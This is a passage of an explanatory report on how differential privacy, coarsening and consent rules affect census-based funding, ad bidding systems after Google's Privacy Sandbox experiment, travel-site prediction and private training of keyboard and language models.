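A small example shows that the methods fail in different ways. Three villages of 100 children each have 8, 12 and 40 poor children. A programme pays each village $1,000 per poor child, so the correct payments are $8,000, $12,000 and $40,000. The attacker has outside data, such as the poverty status of every child but one.

| Method | Payments | Over- and underpayments added up | What the attacker can infer |
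|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (Laplace, ε = 0.5) | Each wrong by $2,000 on average | $6,000 on average | Little: the odds for the last child change by a factor of at most 1.65 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | $10,000, $10,000, $40,000 | $4,000 | Usually nothing, sometimes the exact answer |
| One total for all three villages, split equally | $20,000 each | $40,000 | The exact answer, by subtraction |
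| Suppressing counts below 10, with missing counts paid as zero | $0, $12,000, $40,000 | $8,000 | The missing count, if the total of 60 is public |

Rounding produces smaller dollar errors than noise here, and its advantage would be much larger at ε = 0.1, where the errors from noise would add up to about $30,000. This gives the department some reason to prefer coarsening. But rounding errors can all go in the same direction. If a hundred hamlets have three poor children each, rounding turns every count into zero, and the formula omits all 300 children every year. Noise at ε = 0.5 gives a total that averages 300, with a standard deviation of 28, provided that the agency doesn't remove the negative counts first.

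Merging areas costs nothing if the areas are equally poor. In this example it takes $20,000 from the village with the greatest need.

The kind of protection also differs. If an attacker knows of seven poor children, rounding hides whether one more child is poor, because both 7 and 8 become 10. If the attacker knows of four, the published figure reveals whether that child is poor, because 4 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 10. With an exact total for several villages, an attacker who knows about everyone else can find out about the last child by subtraction, however many people the total covers. Few attackers know that much, but the 2010 reconstruction shows that many overlapping tables can substitute for such knowledge.

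To prevent the subtraction in the last row, the agency must also withhold the count of 12. The formula then has no figure for two of the three villages. If it counts both as zero, they lose $20,000 between them. If it splits the remaining 20 children equally, the errors total only $4,000, so the rule for missing data matters more than the suppression itself. Abowd and colleagues (2022) point out that this protection is brittle. An attacker who learns one withheld number, which may become public years later, can sometimes undo an arbitrarily large part of the suppression pattern.

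The protection from noise also weakens as an agency publishes more tables, but gradually and by a known amount. The agency can publish its exact method and settings without weakening the privacy guarantee, so analysts can allow for the error, as Pujol and colleagues did when they changed the rule for language assistance. With swapping, the Bureau had to keep the details secret, so users could not tell how wrong a figure might be.

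### Why the effect on real decisions is unknown

After 2020, states drew their districts from the noisy data, and agencies used census figures to divide money. Nobody has published the maps or payments that the unprotected counts would have produced, so the regret caused by the noise is unknown. The records stay confidential until 2092.

The demonstration data are the nearest substitute because researchers can use them to compare noisy 2010 figures with those the Bureau originally published. But the Bureau had already altered the original figures by swapping, so differences between the two sets reflect the errors of both methods, and a decision that changes is not necessarily worse. These comparisons can show how often a map or payment would change and which kinds of places tend to gain or lose, but not how far either version is from the best decision.

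A comparison of the ACS before and after the order will have a similar problem, because the population and the survey sample change along with the method. The Bureau could avoid this problem by running a funding formula on the confidential counts, then on noisy, rounded and suppressed versions of them, and publishing only the average loss for places of each size. It plans to release demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment, which would be a good time for this test.

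## Field evidence from advertising, travel sites and phone keyboards

In online advertising, unlike in the census, a company can change the privacy protection for a random share of users and compare them directly with everyone else. Google did this with its Chrome browser in 2024, and a regulator collected the results.

### How a bidding system learns from sales

When someone opens a web page, the site often auctions its advertising space while the page loads. A bidding system decides how much to offer on an advertiser's behalf. In simplified form, it calculates

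bid = P(click) × P(sale after a click) × value of a sale

This is a form of predict-then-optimise. Suppose 5% of viewers click, 2% of those who click buy something, and a sale is worth $50. Showing the ad is then worth 5 cents. A system that estimates 4 cents loses auctions it could have won at a profit, and one that estimates 6 cents sometimes pays more than 5 cents. If the winner pays the second-highest bid and rival bids are equally likely at every price, doubling the error quadruples the regret, because twice as many auctions go wrong and each costs twice as much on average.

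To estimate these probabilities, the system needs data on which earlier ads led to a conversion, meaning a sale or another action the advertiser wants. But the ad appears on one site and the conversion happens on another. Advertising companies usually connect the two with third-party cookies, identifiers that a company stores in a person's browser and reads on every site that carries its code. These cookies also let the company track the person across the web.

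Google announced the Privacy Sandbox in 2019 as a replacement. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, describe ten tools, of which three matter most here:

- Topics gives advertisers a few of a person's broad interests, with an occasional random one mixed in.
- Protected Audience runs the auction inside the browser, so that a shop can advertise to its earlier visitors without tracking them elsewhere.
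- Attribution Reporting matches ads with conversions inside the browser and sends out limited, noisy reports.

These tools would have removed much of what bidding systems learn from. In *CriteoPrivateAds*, Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025) released records of 100 million ads from the advertising company Criteo so that researchers could test bidding models under such limits. About 80 of the roughly 140 features combine a person's behaviour on different sites, so a bidding model could not have used them under the Sandbox. About 30 more describe behaviour on a single site. These would have had to fit into 12 bits in total, enough for 4,096 combinations, and the browser would have added noise to them.

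### What delay, noise and aggregation do to the reports

An event-level report covers a single ad. According to Google's *Constraints on Aggregation Reporting data for Attribution Reporting*, a click could have up to three conversions, each sorted into one of eight types. The browser sent the reports between one hour and 30 days later. By default, it replaced the true data with random data 0.24% of the time.

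The delay makes recent ads look less successful than they were. If a shop cuts its prices today and more people buy, the bidding system may go days without that data and bid too little in the meantime.

Because conversions are rare, a small amount of noise can account for a large share of the recorded sales. Suppose 10,000 people click an ad and 100 of them buy something. The browser randomises about 24 of the clicks, and nearly all of those then appear to have led to a sale, so about a fifth of the apparent buyers are false. An analyst can correct the total by subtracting the expected 24, which leaves a typical error of about 5, but a model that learns from single clicks cannot separate the real buyers from the false ones.

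The privacy gained in return is weak. If the browser sorts conversions into three reporting periods, a click's data can take 2,925 forms, only one of which is "no conversion". If the browser then reports a randomly chosen form 0.24% of the time, ε is about 14 for each click.

Summary reports give advertisers totals across many people. *Summary Reports Optimization in the Privacy Sandbox Attribution Reporting API* (2023) explains that the API caps what each ad can contribute and adds Laplace noise to the totals, which can become very noisy if the API is used carelessly. Suppose an ad can add up to 20 conversions to a campaign's total. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 28, which is 0.6% of the total for a campaign with 5,000 conversions but 57% for one with 50. Lowering the cap to one conversion per ad reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4, but the total then leaves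 out repeat purchases.

*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* describes a field experiment comparing ads that Meta optimised for purchases on advertisers' own sites with ads that it optimised only for clicks. The paper reports that losing the purchase data raised the cost of winning a new customer by 37%, and that small advertisers bore most of the increase. The experiment removed the data entirely, so it doesn't measure the effect of making the data noisier.

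### The Chrome experiment

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversaw Google's test because it was concerned about the effect of removing cookies on competition. Chrome assigned browsers to groups at random:

| Group | Third-party cookies | Sandbox tools for bidding | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | Yes | No | 1% |
| Treatment | No | Yes | 0.75% |
| Control 2 | No | No | 0.25% |

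The difference between the two control groups is the effect of losing cookies, and the difference between Control 2 and the treatment group is the benefit of the tools. In a larger group with 7.5% of traffic, cookies still worked and participating companies agreed to ignore them, which made those results less reliable.

Google (2024) published the effect on websites that sell space through two of its services, Ad Manager and AdSense. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, made the first independent estimate, from more than 200 million ads on over 5,000 sites. The table gives the change in revenue compared with browsers that had cookies:

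| Data | No cookies, no tools | No cookies, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ad Manager | −34% | −20% |
| Google AdSense | −21% | −18% |
| Gu and colleagues | −29.1% | −27.9% |

The last figure comes from AdExchanger's *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?* and matches Gu and colleagues' finding that the tools recovered only 4.2% of the lost revenue. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) covers results from Google and 23 other businesses. Ten of them reported revenue per ad with the tools in place, and the median loss was 30%.

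Gu and colleagues counted ads that never appeared because the auction took too long, which may explain part of their lower recovery rate. Without that adjustment, their estimate was comparable to Google's, according to the CMA. Their study has since appeared in *PNAS*. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* gives the loss without cookies as about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union, with the share recovered still about 4%. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research.

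### What advertisers lost

Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) reports an 89% "recovery" of advertisers' spending on Google Ads. This figure looks much more favourable because Google uses "recovery" differently, to mean that spending was 89% of its level with cookies. Spending fell 11% with the Privacy Sandbox tools and would have fallen about 21% without them, so the tools recovered roughly half of the loss. Compared with cookies, campaigns aimed only at conversions got 3% fewer conversions per dollar on Google Ads and 5% fewer on Display & Video 360, Google's service for larger advertisers.

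Retargeting, which shows ads to people who have already visited the advertiser's site, depends more heavily on cookies. Google found that spending on such campaigns fell by about half even with the tools. *Privacy-Enhanced versus Traditional Retargeting*, by Kobayashi, Johnson and Gu, examined retargeting separately in the same Chrome experiment. PPC Land's *Privacy-enhanced retargeting recovers nearly half of ad performance, study finds* reports that the tools recovered 46% of the lost clicks and 44% of the lost conversions after a click. Per dollar spent, advertisers got 82% as many of these conversions as with cookies. Much of the loss therefore came from advertisers buying fewer ads, which also saved them money.

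Retargeting of this kind also brings in only a small share of most advertisers' conversions, which Kobayashi and colleagues estimated at 4.4%. An advertiser that switched from cookies to the tools replacing them would lose about 3.6% of all its conversions, although this estimate is imprecise.

### Confounders in the experiment

Few companies had adapted their software to the Sandbox, so fewer bidders competed in the treatment group and publishers offered less space there. The tools also slowed auctions, and Gu and colleagues found that 2.9% fewer ads appeared as a result. Wider use might have solved the shortage of bidders and ad space, but it might also have slowed auctions further.

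Advertisers could also move money to browsers that still had cookies. Suppose an advertiser keeps its budget at $1,000 but moves $10 of it from browsers without cookies to browsers with them. Revenue from the treatment group falls, but publishers as a whole lose nothing. If Google had removed cookies from every browser, advertisers could not have moved their money this way, so a 30% loss in a small test group does not mean publishers would have lost 30% of their revenue.

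Other errors made the losses look smaller. Some ad exchanges did not pass on the labels that identified the groups, and the control group lost more labels than the treatment group. Criteo estimated that this could inflate the treatment group's relative revenue by about 50%. Its own test, described in *Privacy Sandbox Testing Results Show Shortfalls to Meet CMA Requirements*, covered most of its 18,000 advertisers and corrected for the missing labels. Some bidding models had also learned from earlier cookie data, which would have gone out of date if cookies had actually been removed.

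The CMA therefore treats the results as a snapshot of tools that were still under development, and not as precise causal estimates.

### How much of the loss came from noise

The 29.1% fall in revenue without cookies came from missing data rather than noise, because bidders in Control 2 had no Sandbox reports to add noise to. Noise can only have limited how much of that loss the Sandbox tools recovered.

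To examine the reports on their own, testers measured the same ads twice, once with cookies and once with Attribution Reporting. Google's *Measurement testing guide* explains that this rules out any change in the number of real conversions. The testers then calculated the error for each campaign:

error = |conversions in the reports − conversions counted with cookies| / conversions counted with cookies

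Google considered an error above 20% very high. On Display & Video 360, more than two thirds of campaigns had errors above that level for conversions after a click, and more than 95% did for conversions after someone only saw an ad. Such errors were less common for conversions after a click because the advertiser's own cookies could still record some of them.

Much of this error had causes other than noise. Google (2024) found that 85% of campaigns had errors of 60% to 100% for conversions after a view. When it counted only ads whose software already supported the tool, the share fell to 65%. The remaining error reflects both noise and other limits. For example, the tool could report at most 20 conversions per ad and track them on only three websites.

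Some testers came closer to isolating the effect of the noise by varying only ε. They recovered materially more conversions at higher values, and they generally argued that only the highest available value gave acceptable results. One found that the default settings favoured large advertisers, as expected when campaigns of every size receive the same amount of noise. The CMA gives no figure for the loss caused by noise alone.

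Google also tested how worse reports affect bidding. It randomly assigned browsers to measurement with cookies or with Attribution Reporting, and trained a separate bidding model on the data from each group. The CMA published the resulting revenue losses only as ranges:

| Google's own sites | All traffic tested | Traffic that relied on cookies for most conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 0–10% | 10–20% |
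| YouTube | 10–20% | 30–40% |

This is the most direct field evidence of how limited reports change a learned system's decisions. But the reports differed from cookie data in delays, caps and missing conversions as well as noise, and Google tested only campaigns its software already supported. The table also gives Google's loss, not the advertisers' regret. If the reports miss half of an advertiser's sales, its system may bid less and so spend less on ads that were worth buying.

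### What became of the Privacy Sandbox

In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove third-party cookies and proposed to let users choose whether to keep them. In April 2025 it also dropped the new prompt for that choice. The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025 because the cookie removal that had worried it was no longer planned.

On 17 October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox tools, including Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting. In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) cites low adoption and the industry's views on the tools' expected value. Google scheduled their removal from Chrome for July 2026. It is still working with other browser makers on a common standard for measuring ads privately.

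Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week for six months and found that use of most of the tools was already declining before the announcement. The exception was CHIPS, which confines a third-party cookie to the site where the company set it. Half of the sites used it, but three quarters still used ordinary third-party cookies.

The tools also differed in how well they protected privacy. Grib and colleagues cite a proof that Attribution Reporting satisfies differential privacy, but they also cite several studies that re-identified people by combining the information Topics revealed over time.

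### Consent on travel sites

A law can also remove data from a learned system by letting people refuse collection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied its effect on a company that tracks visitors to many online travel agencies and predicts who will buy. They compared EU and non-EU countries before and after the law.

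The number of consumers in the company's data fell by 12.5% relative to the comparison countries, but the company could follow the rest for longer. The researchers think this is because many people who refused consent had previously deleted their cookies to protect their privacy. Someone who visits four times, deletes their cookies after each visit and buys a ticket on the last one looks like four people, three of whom bought nothing. When such people leave the data, the remaining histories are more accurate.

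Advertisers paid more for each remaining consumer, which offset part of the loss. The company's predictions of purchases did not become significantly worse. The comparison is valid only if travel shopping would otherwise have changed in the same way inside and outside the EU. It also counts cookies rather than people, so the share of people who disappeared may be smaller than 12.5%.

### Phone keyboards and language models

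Google's keyboard, Gboard, suggests the next word as people type. Google trains the model on people's phones with federated learning, and the server adds noise to the combined updates. In 2022 Google described a Spanish model trained over 2,000 rounds, with 6,500 devices in each. The privacy guarantee covers everything a device contributes, with an ε of about 9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Google reported that this model was better than the one it replaced. But the earlier model also used noise, though without a meaningful formal guarantee, and the new one used a better training algorithm. The comparison therefore shows that Google could add a guarantee without making the product worse, but it doesn't show how good a model without noise would have been. Google later deployed more than twenty such models and trained two of them with secure aggregation, which makes false updates harder to filter out.

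In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained from scratch with DP at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google judged it about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier, but compared them only on benchmarks. The privacy guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so a fact that appears in many sequences has weaker protection.

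### Fake viewers

Advertising auctions also have attackers. In the Chrome experiment, bots posing as people distorted the sizes of the test groups, and Ad Manager and some other testers had to filter out the bots.

Fraud of this kind has caused measured losses. In 2018 US prosecutors charged eight people over two schemes that sold advertising space no human ever looked at. In one, rented servers loaded ads on imitation websites, and businesses paid more than $7 million for those ads. In the other, the operators used a network of infected computers, and businesses paid more than $29 million. These sums cover what advertisers spent on fake views, but not any losses from a system using the false data to set later bids.

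Companies often detect such programs by tracking browsers, which puts fraud prevention in conflict with privacy. One Sandbox tool, Private State Tokens, was meant to avoid this conflict. A site that trusts a visitor issues a signed token, which other sites can accept as evidence that the visitor is human without learning the visitor's identity. Google has kept the tool, but Grib and colleagues found no sign that its use is growing.
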